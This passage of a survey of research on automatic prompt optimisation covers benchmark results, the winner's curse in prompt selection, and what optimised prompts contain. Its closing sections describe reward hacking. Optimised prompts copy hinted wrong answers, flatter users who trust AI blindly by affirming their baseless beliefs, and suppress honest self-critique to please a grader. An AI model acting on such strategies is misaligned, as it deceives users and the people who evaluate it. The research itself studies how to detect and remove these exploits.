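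Liu and colleagues' own optimiser, BudgetAPO, does use failures, showing the optimiser model up to three failed cases. It scores every candidate prompt on the same 10 to 30 cases, with more cases for tasks where scores vary more. It averaged 63.5% with 250 calls. GEPA needed 1,000 calls to match it on Gemma 4 31B. The call limit did not include calls to the optimiser model. This favours methods that send it long requests.

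### Six optimisers on chess

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tests six optimisers on a task that is easy to score but hard for language models. The task model receives a chess position as text, with a list of legal moves, and must name the best one. It solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution. The seed prompt was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", and the search and the test each used 559 puzzles.

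The six optimisers are BootstrapFewShot, BootstrapRandomSearch, COPRO, SIMBA, MIPROv2 and GEPA. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote and revised the prompts for those that need an optimiser model. BootstrapFewShot and BootstrapRandomSearch, both from DSPy, only add worked examples. The first collects them from the model's successful runs. The second tries many random sets of such examples and keeps the best, which makes it a plain search over examples. COPRO rewrites instructions using only scores. SIMBA compares successful and failed attempts, then adds either a written rule or a successful attempt to the prompt.

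The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs, for four of the six optimisers.

| Task model | Unoptimised | Random search over examples | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 9.3 | not applicable |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
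| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | seed kept | 30.1 | 31.5 | seed kept |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 32.2 | 32.7 |

The full study had 141 runs, three for each of 47 combinations of model and optimiser. The average score rose in 25 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed level in two. In the other four, every run returned the seed prompt. Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite each had at least one statistically significant gain, and the other four models had none. Lesort and colleagues did not adjust their tests for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the 14 significant gains could be due to chance. Changes ranged from a gain of 7.6 points, for Flash Lite with SIMBA, to a loss of 8.5 points, when BootstrapFewShot added examples to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt.

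GEPA beat random search over examples on six of the eight models, but the two methods had the same average gain because random search did much better on Flash Lite. All four optimisers that reuse successful attempts as worked examples raised that model's score by 6 to 8 points, while GEPA, which mainly wrote instructions, raised it by 0.7.

GEPA's feedback was also less specific than on HotpotQA, where it names the missing articles. After a legal but wrong move, for example, the feedback was a reminder to look again at checks, captures, threats and replies, sometimes with the right move added. Lesort and colleagues ran each optimiser at its recommended settings, so the comparison shows what a user would get by default, not which method is best at equal cost.

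### Scarce data and strong fixed prompts

Singh's MAGE study tested whether an optimiser needs access to failures. It used GPT-4o Mini and 80 difficult arithmetic problems, 30 for training and 50 for testing, with five runs per method.

| Prompt or method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 62.4% |
| Handwritten request to reason step by step | 68.0% |
| Handwritten prompt for these problems | 70.0% |
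| OPRO (scores only) | 62.4% (seed kept) |
| Self-Refine (criticism without failed cases) | 62.4% (seed kept) |
| GEPA, as re-implemented by Singh | 34.0% |
| MAGE | 46.4% |

MAGE adds a memory of earlier searches, a Pareto frontier over accuracy, length and safety, and an evaluator that adjusts as the search runs. Singh concludes that reflection on failures is essential, because OPRO and Self-Refine never improved on the seed prompt. The table supports only the claim that failures moved the search, since the prompts it moved to scored 16 to 28 points below the seed prompt. In one run, GEPA raised its accuracy on the training problems from 33% to 40% while building a prompt that did badly on the test problems. Singh blames overfitting, since a few similar failures among 30 cases can dominate what the optimiser model reads. The seed prompt scored 33% on those training problems and 62% on the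 test problems, so the two sets, or the ways of scoring them, also differed a good deal.

The re-implementation and the small test set make the exact figures unreliable, but the handwritten prompts scored much higher and needed no training data. MIPROv2 also did worse than a handwritten prompt. It started from DSPy's standard request for step-by-step reasoning, which scored 71.1%, and finished at 68.9%.

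Reflection on failures did help in Singh's last experiment. A model with 1.5 billion weights acted as a phone assistant and had to call a taxi-booking tool whenever a user asked for transport. At first it chose the right tool for one of 20 requests (5%) and usually set an alarm instead. After two rounds of reflection it reached 95%. These scores come from the requests that guided the search, and Singh compared the result only with the unoptimised prompt. Still, repeatedly choosing the wrong tool is a mistake that is obvious from a few failures.

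### What seeing failures adds, task by task

*What Should the Reflector See?* varies only the information given to the optimiser model, in a search that resembles GEPA's and uses Qwen3.5 9B in both roles. In one version, the optimiser writes prompts "blind", from the current prompt and a task description, and the search then tests them on labelled cases. In another, the optimiser also reads failed cases.

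| Benchmark | Seed prompt | Written blind, then tested | Written from failures, then tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 34.0 | 46.3 | 67.7 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 62.7 | 68.2 | 70.2 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 65.3 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| HotpotQA | 37.6 | 37.6 | 36.9 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Average | 45.9 | 50.4 | 53.9 |

The failure-based version scored higher than the blind one on average, but only because of LiveBench-Math. On the other four benchmarks, the blind version averaged 51.4 and the failure-based one 50.4. The blind version also did worse without a quick check on three cases before full validation, averaging 47.3. Each figure comes from one search, and the versions ran for the same number of rounds but used different numbers of rollouts.

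Once the optimiser model sees errors, how the search uses them may matter less. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compared three searches that shared an outer loop and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the prompts. The first sampled varied rewrites of the best prompt from a summary of its errors. The second used crossover and mutation, also with error summaries. The third, SAGE, had a team of agents analyse the errors with code before writing any prompts.

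On translating financial formulas, SAGE scored 86.5% and the other two methods each scored 85.5%, against 67.5% for the unoptimised model. SAGE's lead was two questions out of 200, and it used the most model calls per round. The other two methods each won one of the other tasks, labelling items in financial text and completing multi-step tasks in simulated apps, but the best and worst of the three were less than 2 points apart on both. Zhu and colleagues suggest that deep diagnosis is worthwhile when one reasoning error leads to others.

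Across the studies, the type of task explains more than the type of optimiser:

- **Following precise instructions.** Three studies agree that failures add little on IFBench. DCPS beat GEPA there with both models, blind writing beat failure-based writing, and BudgetAPO scored slightly higher when Liu and colleagues hid the failed cases. Lessons about particular training constraints probably don't carry over to the new ones in the test set.
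- **Mathematics.** Here the studies conflict. Reflection won on LiveBench-Math in both Chen's audit and *What Should the Reflector See?*, but it did serious damage on Singh's arithmetic problems, and the trained writer gained little on GSM8K. The amount of data may explain part of this, since the search on LiveBench-Math had 98 training cases in *What Should the Reflector See?* and Singh's had 30.
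- **Finding and combining documents.** GEPA and the trained writer both did well on HotpotQA when the prompts controlled the searches. *What Should the Reflector See?* fetched the passages in advance, so a prompt could only change how the model read them, and neither version in the table improved on the seed prompt. On HoVer, plain search overtook GEPA once it had the same number of rollouts.
- **Classification.** Training the writer added nothing on standard classification tasks. Criticism can still help when the labels are hard to guess, as ProTeGi's did on Liar in the tests by Yan and colleagues.

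## How much of a gain is chance, and when there is one to find

An optimiser that returns its highest-scoring prompt will usually report a gain, even if none of its prompts is better than the seed. Every score contains some luck because it comes from a limited sample of questions, so the highest-scoring prompt tends to be a lucky one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### The best of 20 equal prompts

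Suppose a search writes $N$ prompts that all have the same true accuracy $p$ as the seed, and scores each one on $n$ questions. The measured accuracy of prompt $i$ is roughly

$$\hat{s}_i=p+\sigma Z_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard error, the typical distance between measured and true accuracy, and $Z_i$ is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each $Z_i$ is zero on average, but the largest of several is not. If $\kappa_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ draws, then

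$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat{s}_i\big]=p+\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

The seed's score is $p$ on average, so the search can expect an apparent gain of $\sigma\,\kappa_N$ when the real gain is zero.

If 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on 100 questions, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.21/100}$, or 4.6 points, and $\kappa_{20}$ is 1.87, so the expected apparent gain is about 8.6 points. The winner will score nearly 79% on average, although its true accuracy is still 70%. The table gives the same calculation for other searches.

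| Prompts compared | 30 questions | 100 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 15.6 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 21.0 | 11.5 | 6.6 |

The size of the false gain depends more on the number of questions than on the number of prompts. With 100 questions, going from 20 prompts to 100 adds 2.9 points of false gain. With 20 prompts, cutting the questions from 100 to 30 adds 7 points.

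### Shared questions and fresh ones

The figure of 8.6 points assumes that the prompts' errors are independent, so that one prompt's success on a question says nothing about another's. A real search scores all its prompts on the same questions, and some questions are easy or hard for every prompt. If the sample happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, including the seed's, and the winner's lead stays the same. Only the questions on which prompts get different results can produce a lead. If any two of the prompts differ on a share $q$ of the questions, the expected apparent gain is

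$$\kappa_N\sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}$$

Two prompts that are each 70% accurate and make errors independently differ in correctness on 42% of questions, which again gives an expected gain of 8.6 points from chance. If they differ on only 10.5%, the expected gain halves to 4.3 points.

A fresh test set removes this bias because the winner's luck came from the questions the search used. On 100 new questions, the winner scores 70% on average, the same as the seed. A single test is still noisy, though. If the winner and the seed differ on a fraction $q$ = 10.5% of questions, the gap between their scores on $n$ = 100 new questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{q/n}$, or 3.2 points, so one test can easily show a gain of 3 points where there is none.

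The protection also ends once somebody uses the test set to choose, as in some of the published results for ProTeGi and batched GEPA.

### The winner's curse in real searches

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model saw four of its failures and wrote four new instructions, and the search kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the search never used. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the 600. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

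In some runs, every new instruction was scored on the 600 questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence seed often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task. When most rewrites are worse than the current instruction, many of the accepted ones are also worse and scored higher by chance. Suppose a rewrite is 3 points worse than the current instruction, and the standard error of the comparison is also 3 points. The rewrite will look better 16% of the time, and in those cases by 1.6 points on average.

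Validation scores also overstated the gains of established optimisers, by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 for MIPROv2 with 16 validation questions. Stricter rules for accepting a change, including statistical tests and a second check on other questions, did not reliably beat keeping whichever prompt scored higher. Scoring the seed and final prompts on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

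*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. On the data used to pick it, the best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. That reference weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally, so part of the gap is probably a real difference between the best prompt and the average one.

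### A chance baseline

The formula needs assumptions that real prompts don't meet exactly, but a researcher who has kept every prompt's answers can estimate the effect of chance directly. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, did this for three classification tasks:

- **CivilComments:** whether an online comment is toxic, with comments grouped by which of eight identities they mention.
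- **MultiNLI:** whether one sentence contradicts another, in ten genres of text.
- **Multilingual toxicity:** whether a comment is toxic, in six languages.

They ran APE, ProTeGi, EvoPrompt, GEPA and other optimisers with Gemma 3 12B as the task model. They added 11 versions of the seed prompt that changed only its rule for unsure cases. They scored each prompt by its accuracy on its worst group, with both classes weighted equally. A developer might choose this score to make sure that a toxicity filter works for comments about every identity.

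The chance baseline is the gain that the best of $N$ prompts would show on average if none of them were really better than the seed. The calculation has four steps:

1. Make a new test set of the same size by drawing examples at random from the real one, with repeats allowed.
2. Work out every prompt's gain over the seed on this new set, using the saved answers.
3. Subtract each prompt's gain on the real test set, which leaves only random variation.
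4. Record the largest of the $N$ results.

Marchenko and Somov repeated this 4,000 times. The average of the recorded numbers is the chance baseline, and the share that reach the real best gain is the p-value. Every prompt uses the same random draw in each repetition, so the method accounts for shared questions without a formula.

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
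| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best gain, worst group | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Expected by chance | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
| Best gain, whole test set | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Expected by chance | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than chance alone would give. Most of the prompts made the model significantly more or less likely to call a comment toxic, but none made it significantly better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The gain on MultiNLI was 2.7 times what chance alone would give and is probably real.

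### How the worst group adds noise or hides a gain

Reporting the worst group's score adds another selection, because the lowest of several noisy scores is low partly by chance. Each group also contains only a fraction of the test examples, so its score is noisier. Together these effects made the chance baseline about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test set.

The noise is greatest when the groups have similar scores. On CivilComments, the lowest-scoring group stayed lowest in fewer than half of the random draws, so one prompt's gain may be measured on comments about white people and another's on comments about Muslims. On the other two tasks, the same group stayed lowest in about nine draws out of ten.

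Marchenko and Somov also split the MultiNLI examples into random groups without changing the model's answers. Of the 22 optimised prompts, 17 had significant gains when the whole test set was treated as one group, but none did when it was split into ten. The prompts were as good as before, but each group was too small to show a significant gain.

The worst-group score can also hide an improvement. With the seed prompt, Amharic had the lowest score on multilingual toxicity, at 72.1%, and German scored 77.7%. One GEPA prompt raised Amharic to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points, but German fell to 74.5%. German was now the worst group, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. Marchenko and Somov therefore recommend also reporting the gain for the group that was worst at the start. Four prompts had significant gains by that measure, but none of the gains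 held on two other task models.

All three tasks have two possible answers and equal numbers of each, so these effects may be larger or smaller on other tasks. Marchenko and Somov preregistered 18 predictions about their follow-up experiments, of which five held, nine failed and four held in part.

### The "coin flip" study

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang and colleagues compared six optimisers on four tasks, with three runs for each combination. The optimisers were APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder, a DSPy-style search for worked examples, and the researchers' own evolutionary method, PROSE. Each optimiser tested about 100 candidates on 20 training questions, and the researchers scored the final prompts on 100 other questions. The table gives Claude Haiku 4.5's average test score with the unoptimised prompt, then the points each method added or lost.

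| Method | Feedback-Bench | HelpSteer2 | WildBench | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised score | 82.4 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 76.0 |
| APE | −0.1 | +1.3 | −0.9 | +0.6 |
| OPRO | −1.0 | +5.8 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| EvoPrompt | −0.4 | +6.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Promptbreeder | +1.1 | +6.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Worked examples | −0.5 | +1.8 | −3.8 | +0.2 |
| PROSE | −0.3 | +6.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the unoptimised prompt, and about half would do so by chance if optimisation had no effect. But results differed by task. On HelpSteer2, every method's average beat the unoptimised prompt, by up to 6.8 points. The share of runs that scored below the unoptimised prompt was therefore probably higher than 49% on the other three tasks, although the losses there were mostly small. Averaged over the six methods, the loss was 0.2 points on Feedback-Bench, 0.8 on WildBench and 0.2 on XSum. The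 search for worked examples caused most of the WildBench loss.

On HelpSteer2, the model must grade answers against a rubric and give the result in a fixed data format. Haiku can do this but writes ordinary prose unless told otherwise. The three methods that gained more than 6 points all did so with a prompt that specified the format. The other three tasks accept free text, which Haiku already writes well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation is worthwhile when the model has an ability it doesn't use by default. They say HelpSteer2 had headroom, meaning that a better prompt could raise the score a good deal, and the other tasks had little.

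How much optimisation can improve a prompt depends on the model as well as the task. On Amazon Nova Lite, a cheaper model, only Promptbreeder beat the unoptimised prompt on HelpSteer2, while four of the six methods beat it on Feedback-Bench. Across the six methods and four tasks, 14 of the 24 average scores were below the unoptimised score. Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting site Metaculus, saw a similar difference between models when optimising prompts for predicting events. GPT-4.1's score rose from 15.0 to 21.5 with the best prompt, though the margins of error overlapped. DeepSeek-R1 started at 20.3, and neither of its two optimised prompts beat that.

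Twenty questions are very few for choosing among 100 candidate prompts, which limits what we can conclude from the study about optimisers in general. If answers were marked only right or wrong and the errors were independent, the best of 100 prompts that were all 70% accurate would appear to gain about 26 points by chance. The study's graded scores are probably less noisy, but the methods that revise prompts over several rounds still scored up to 5.6 points higher in training than on the test. APE, which doesn't revise prompts, had no such gap. Zhang and colleagues reply that 20 questions is a realistic number for most users.

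The study also left out ProTeGi and GEPA, so it did not test search guided by written criticism or full traces. This may matter little on HelpSteer2, since plain search can also find a missing output format. In Chen's audit, plain search matched GEPA's average gain. The omission matters more on tasks where the prompt needs facts that only the failures contain.

### Whether the prompts of two modules interact

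Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a system with several modules needs an optimiser that adjusts all the prompts together. It does if the best prompt for one module depends on the prompt used in another. Otherwise, a user can find the best prompt for each module separately, which takes 20 tests instead of 100 for two modules with ten possible prompts each.

They wrote ten prompts for each module of a two-module system and ran all 100 pairs on 30 questions. They did this for three tasks (multi-document questions from HotpotQA, news summaries and short programs) with both Haiku and Nova Lite, for 18,000 runs in all. An analysis of variance then split each score into parts:

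$$Y_{ijk}=\mu+d_k+a_i+b_j+(ab)_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $d_k$ is the effect of question $k$, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the effects of the two modules' prompts, $(ab)_{ij}$ is their interaction, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is what remains. Without interaction, a first-module prompt that adds 3 points adds them whichever prompt the second module uses.

The interaction between the two prompts accounted for 0.2% to 2.2% of the variation and was never significant (all p > 0.52). Question difficulty accounted for 19% to 91%. In each of the six settings, the best pair scored at most 3.3 points higher than the pair made by choosing the best prompts separately.

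These results support optimising modules separately in systems like the ones tested, but the prompts also had very little effect on their own. With Haiku on HotpotQA, the choice of prompt for the two modules explained 0.05% and 0.37% of the variation. On the same benchmark, the query prompt that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini helped raise the score by 31 points. Ten prompts written in advance may not include any that change a module's work so much, even if they differ in strategy, tone and structure. It is still unknown whether prompts with larger effects interact. Zhang and colleagues expect more interaction in systems with three or more modules, feedback loops or strict data formats between modules.

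### A cheap test for headroom

Zhang and colleagues propose testing whether a task has room for improvement before running a full search. The user has a model write 10 to 20 prompts, scores them on 20 held-out questions, and compares the best with the unoptimised prompt. If the best one leads by more than 2 points, they consider the task worth optimising. The test takes about ten minutes and costs about $5. On Haiku, the rule separates HelpSteer2, where the best gain was 6.8 points, from the other three tasks, where the best gains were 1.1, 0.7 and 0.6. They did not try the threshold on new tasks, so its success on these four is weak evidence that it would work on others.

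The winner's curse also affects the test. On 20 questions scored right or wrong, one question is worth 5 points. If prompts differ on 10.5% of questions, the best of 10 to 20 equally good prompts will score 8 to 10 points above the unoptimised one on average. Optimisation would then look worthwhile for almost every task tested this way.

A safer version picks the best prompt on one set of questions and compares it with the unoptimised prompt on another. This removes the bias but needs far more data to detect a small gain. Under the same assumption, a standard error of 1 point, small enough to distinguish a 2-point gain from chance, requires about 1,000 fresh questions. With 100 fresh questions, the test can still detect gains as large as the one on HelpSteer2.

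### When more questions don't help

One reply to the coin-flip study is that a larger training set would have let the optimisers find real gains. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, show that this depends on the task. They split the variation in measured scores among $N$ prompts into luck and real differences. If the model answers each of $K$ questions $M$ times with every prompt, the expected variance of the scores is

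$$\underbrace{\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{\bar v}{KM}}_{\text{luck}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n-\bar p)^2}_{\text{real differences}}$$

Here $p_n$ is the true accuracy of prompt $n$ on the $K$ questions, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_n$ over all the prompts. $\bar v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over every prompt and question, and measures how unpredictable the answers are. A search can succeed only if the prompts' true accuracies differ enough to be distinguished from chance variation.

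More questions reduce the luck in the scores, but they can also shrink the real differences between prompts. Suppose prompt P solves one question 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, while prompt Q does the reverse. The two prompts differ by 40 points on each question, but both average 60%. On competition mathematics (AIME), different prompts did better on different questions, and adding questions made the differences between prompts harder to detect. On IFBench, a prompt that helped with one request tended to help with others, so the ratio of real differences to luck stayed about the same as the set grew.

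Gao and colleagues therefore picked the pair of AIME 2024 questions on which 16 prompts differed most, and trained a prompt writer only on those two. Qwen3 4B both wrote and followed the prompts. The table gives the test accuracy.

| Training method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 47.0 | 54.4 |
| GEPA (15 training, 15 validation questions) | 46.9 | 54.2 |
| Trained writer, all 30 questions | 47.2 | 54.6 |
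| Trained writer, best pair of questions | 54.0 | 62.2 |
| Trained writer, another high-ranking pair | 50.1 | 57.2 |

The 7-point gain on AIME 2025 is unlikely to be luck, because it is large and the same prompt also improved results on two other competitions. Its size depends heavily on which questions the method picks. Another pair gave less than half the gain, and training on a single question gave little or no gain. On a smaller model, the best pair gained only 1.4 points on AIME 2025. On IFBench, which already had a clear signal, training on fewer questions lowered the score. GEPA and the writer trained on all 64 questions scored 39.1 and 39.5, while the writer trained on 16 selected questions scored 37.4.

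These results also show that the headroom test can miss a possible gain. A better prompt for AIME existed, but the ordinary searches did not improve on their starting point. A user who tried 20 prompts and saw no gain would have been wrong to conclude that the task had no headroom.

### Systems of several agents

Another reply is that harder systems leave more for a prompt to improve. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) used a version of GEPA to optimise the prompts of multi-agent systems, in which several models with their own roles work on one problem. Qwen3.5 9B did the tasks in four layouts, which differed in how the agents communicated. The table gives the average score on nine tasks in reasoning, coding and tool use.

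| Layout | Unoptimised | Optimised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 49.9 | 54.1 | +4.2 |
| Agents work separately, then vote | 58.3 | 57.8 | −0.5 |
| Each agent passes its work to the next | 58.4 | 58.9 | +0.5 |
| A coordinator hands out subtasks | 56.2 | 57.8 | +1.6 |
| All agents exchange messages | 59.0 | 61.3 | +2.3 |

All four multi-agent layouts gained less than the single agent. They also started 6 to 9 points higher, so they may have had less headroom. Of the 36 combinations of task and multi-agent layout, 16 improved, 8 got worse and 12 did not change. Results also tended to worsen as teams grew. On a question-answering task and a coding task, the average change fell from +2.4 points with two agents to −2.1 with ten.

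The largest gain in the study, 24 points, came from a weak starting point. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, a chain of agents built with the CrewAI library rose from 60% to 84% after optimisation. A chain built with another library started at 84% and fell to 80%. BFCL scores move in steps of 4 points, as they would with 25 test questions, so the 24-point gain is probably six more correct answers.

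Bai and Shi used only 25 training and 25 validation questions for each system, and kept the seed prompts unless the new ones beat them on validation. One voting system still lost 16 points on a set of mathematics problems, because a check on 25 questions can easily let a harmful prompt through. The study therefore does not test whether larger systems have more room to improve when data are plentiful. GEPA's large gains on HotpotQA and HoVer came with up to 300 validation questions and detailed feedback.

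Bai and Shi also report that optimisation helps more when agents exchange messages in a fixed format. GEPA's average gain was 1.6 points with free text and 4.3 with a strict template. Most of this difference comes from the starting scores, which were 21.1 with free text and 17.9 with the template. After optimisation the scores were 22.8 and 22.1, so the template gave GEPA more room to improve but did not produce a better system.

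## What optimised prompts say, and whether they work on other models

A gain too large to be chance still leaves open what the search has learned. Since an optimised prompt is ordinary text, a person can look for the answer by reading it. The parts that raise the score are of three kinds:

- Task knowledge is information about the task or system that the task model would otherwise lack. GEPA's query prompt for HotpotQA, for example, explains what the first search tends to miss.
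- Format and working advice covers how to present the answer and how carefully to work. On MATH-500, GEPA's two revisions mostly told the model what to put in the final box.
- Exploitation raises the score through a weakness in the metric or the test cases. APE's rhyming instruction did this when it told the model to return the input word.

Task knowledge in an optimised prompt stays useful as long as the task stays the same, but an exploit is useless or harmful to anyone who wants the task done.

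A prompt can also raise the score by containing answers. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) checked 19 optimisation runs in which the optimiser model had seen every success and failure on the validation cases. Sixteen of the final prompts shared no eight-word sequence with the benchmark examples, though this check would miss a paraphrase. In the 17 runs that changed the seed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation set and 5.2 on the test set, so most of the gain carried over to new cases.

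### A false rule that raised accuracy

Melcer and colleagues picked one prompt that did especially well on the Web of Lies puzzles and worked out why. In that run, the optimiser model received only scores and comments from a critic, which was also Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The correct answers were used only to improve the critic's own prompt.

The decisive rule appeared in these steps:

1. On a minibatch of three puzzles, the task model answered "unknown" for every person.
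2. The critic gave all three solutions a score of 0. For one puzzle, it stated that all three people in the question told the truth. In fact, the clues do not settle whether one of them does.
3. The feedback on the outputs correctly noted that the task model gave up too easily. It then added that these puzzles always have definite answers.
4. The feedback on the prompt repeated this claim and asked for more persistence.
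5. The new prompt included the claim, with a warning against answering "unknown" too soon.

Two updates later, the prompt's wording was stronger. It called the claim critical, put "ALWAYS" in capitals, and described any temptation to answer "unknown" as a sign that the model should dig deeper.

The final prompt had eight sections, most of them sensible advice about tracking each person's status and checking for contradictions. Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt with each section left out and with each section alone, five times per version. Only the third section, which contained the false rule, affected accuracy. The closing reminder repeats the rule, so leaving out the third section did not remove the rule completely.

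Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking. "Unknown" is rarely the right answer in Web of Lies, and Claude is usually wrong when it gives that answer. Suppose "unknown" is the right answer to 10 of 100 puzzles. A model answers "unknown" to 40 puzzles, including those 10, and gets 50 of the other 60 right, for a score of 60. A prompt that forbids "unknown" makes the model get all 10 unsolvable puzzles wrong, but its score rises to 70 if it solves 20 of the 30 puzzles it had wrongly called "unknown".

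The problem did not show up on the test set because "unknown" is rare there too. The same rule could lower the score on a collection with more unsolvable puzzles.

When the optimiser model did see the correct answers, it usually wrote a milder and more accurate rule, such as "try several approaches before concluding 'unknown'". This worked less well because Claude often only partly followed the rule and still gave up early.

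### Searches with a deliberately flawed reward

The Web of Lies rule was an accident. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, built flaws into the reward on purpose to see whether the optimised prompts would reveal them. Raising a score through such a flaw instead of doing the task is known as reward hacking. They used three tasks:

- **Hinted exam questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, such as a black square beside one option. On those questions, the reward went to the hinted answer. On the rest, it went to the right one.
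- **Targeted sycophancy.** A user asks about a baseless belief, for example that streetlights are watching them. Notes on past conversations show whether this user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. The reward favoured sensible replies to sceptical users and agreement with trusting ones.
- **Word chains.** The model links two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a set phrase, then lists reasons why each link might be invalid. A grader model reads the whole response, so honest self-criticism can cost marks.

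GEPA optimised prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, in separate runs with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as optimiser models. Biddulph and Carroll also scored the behaviour they wanted, but withheld this intended score from the search. The table describes the highest-reward prompts. The exploit rate covers only cases where the flaw was available.

| Task | Flawed reward | Intended score | Exploit rate |
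|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted exam questions (six kinds of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Targeted sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These prompts describe the exploit openly. One tells the model to look for an answer tag in the question's metadata and copy the letter. The sycophancy prompt sorts users into believers and sceptics by their past behaviour. It tells the model to agree enthusiastically with believers, citing quantum physics, but to tell sceptics clearly that no evidence exists and recommend that they see a professional. The word-chain prompt mixes all three kinds of content. It gives the scoring scale and useful linking words, provides an answer template, and tells the model to call every link valid and never express doubt.

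### Reading a prompt and reading a trained model's reasoning

Biddulph and Carroll also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with reinforcement learning on the same flawed rewards. People can't read an exploit directly from a model's weights, so they usually read the reasoning it writes before it answers. A judge model assessed whether each optimised prompt or piece of reasoning clearly stated the exploit. Among systems that often exploited the reward, the judge found clear statements of the exploit more consistently in the prompts than in the reasoning.

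Part of this result could be circular, because three of the four versions of GEPA asked the optimiser model to look for exploits. Biddulph and Carroll added this request because the optimiser models seemed reluctant to suggest any. Without it, GEPA did just as well at finding and stating exploits on the exam questions, but found them much less often on the other two tasks. On word chains, only one run without the request exploited the reward more than 60% of the time. The judge found the exploit stated for 32% of that run's exploiting answers, compared with 93% when GEPA was asked to look for exploits and 1% for the reasoning of trained models.

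The choice of judge also affects the size of the gap. A second judge model disagreed with the first on 4% of prompts and 18% of reasoning texts. Reasoning is harder to classify because a model may mention a hint and then give the hinted answer without connecting the two. On sycophancy, using the second judge would raise the share of stated exploits in the reasoning of the most exploitative models from 45% to about 75%, which is still below the share for prompts.

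The tasks also favour prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without any reasoning, where they expected prompts to be most informative. When an exploit takes several steps, such as cheating on a programming test, the model's reasoning often reveals it, so a prompt may offer no advantage.

Reinforcement learning still reached higher rewards than any prompt on two of the three tasks, although it needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model. A prompt search can therefore miss an exploit that training would find. To reduce this risk, Biddulph and Carroll showed the optimiser model the trained model's answers and rewards. This raised the average reward on word chains by 0.18 but made no significant difference on the other two tasks. The method can also be used to find out what training has taught a model, since the prompt that imitates the trained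 model describes that model's strategy.

### Editing the exploit out

Another advantage of prompts over weights is that a person who finds an unwanted instruction can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro do this in place of a person, giving it a description of the exploit to remove. Across the three tasks, the flawed reward fell, the intended score rose, and the model exploited the reward less often.

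On word chains, editing the prompts with a specific definition of reward hacking raised the intended score from 0.39 to 0.49 and cut the exploit rate from 47% to 25%. When Gemini had only a general definition, its edits changed little and the exploit rate was still 43%. It left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to an editor who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

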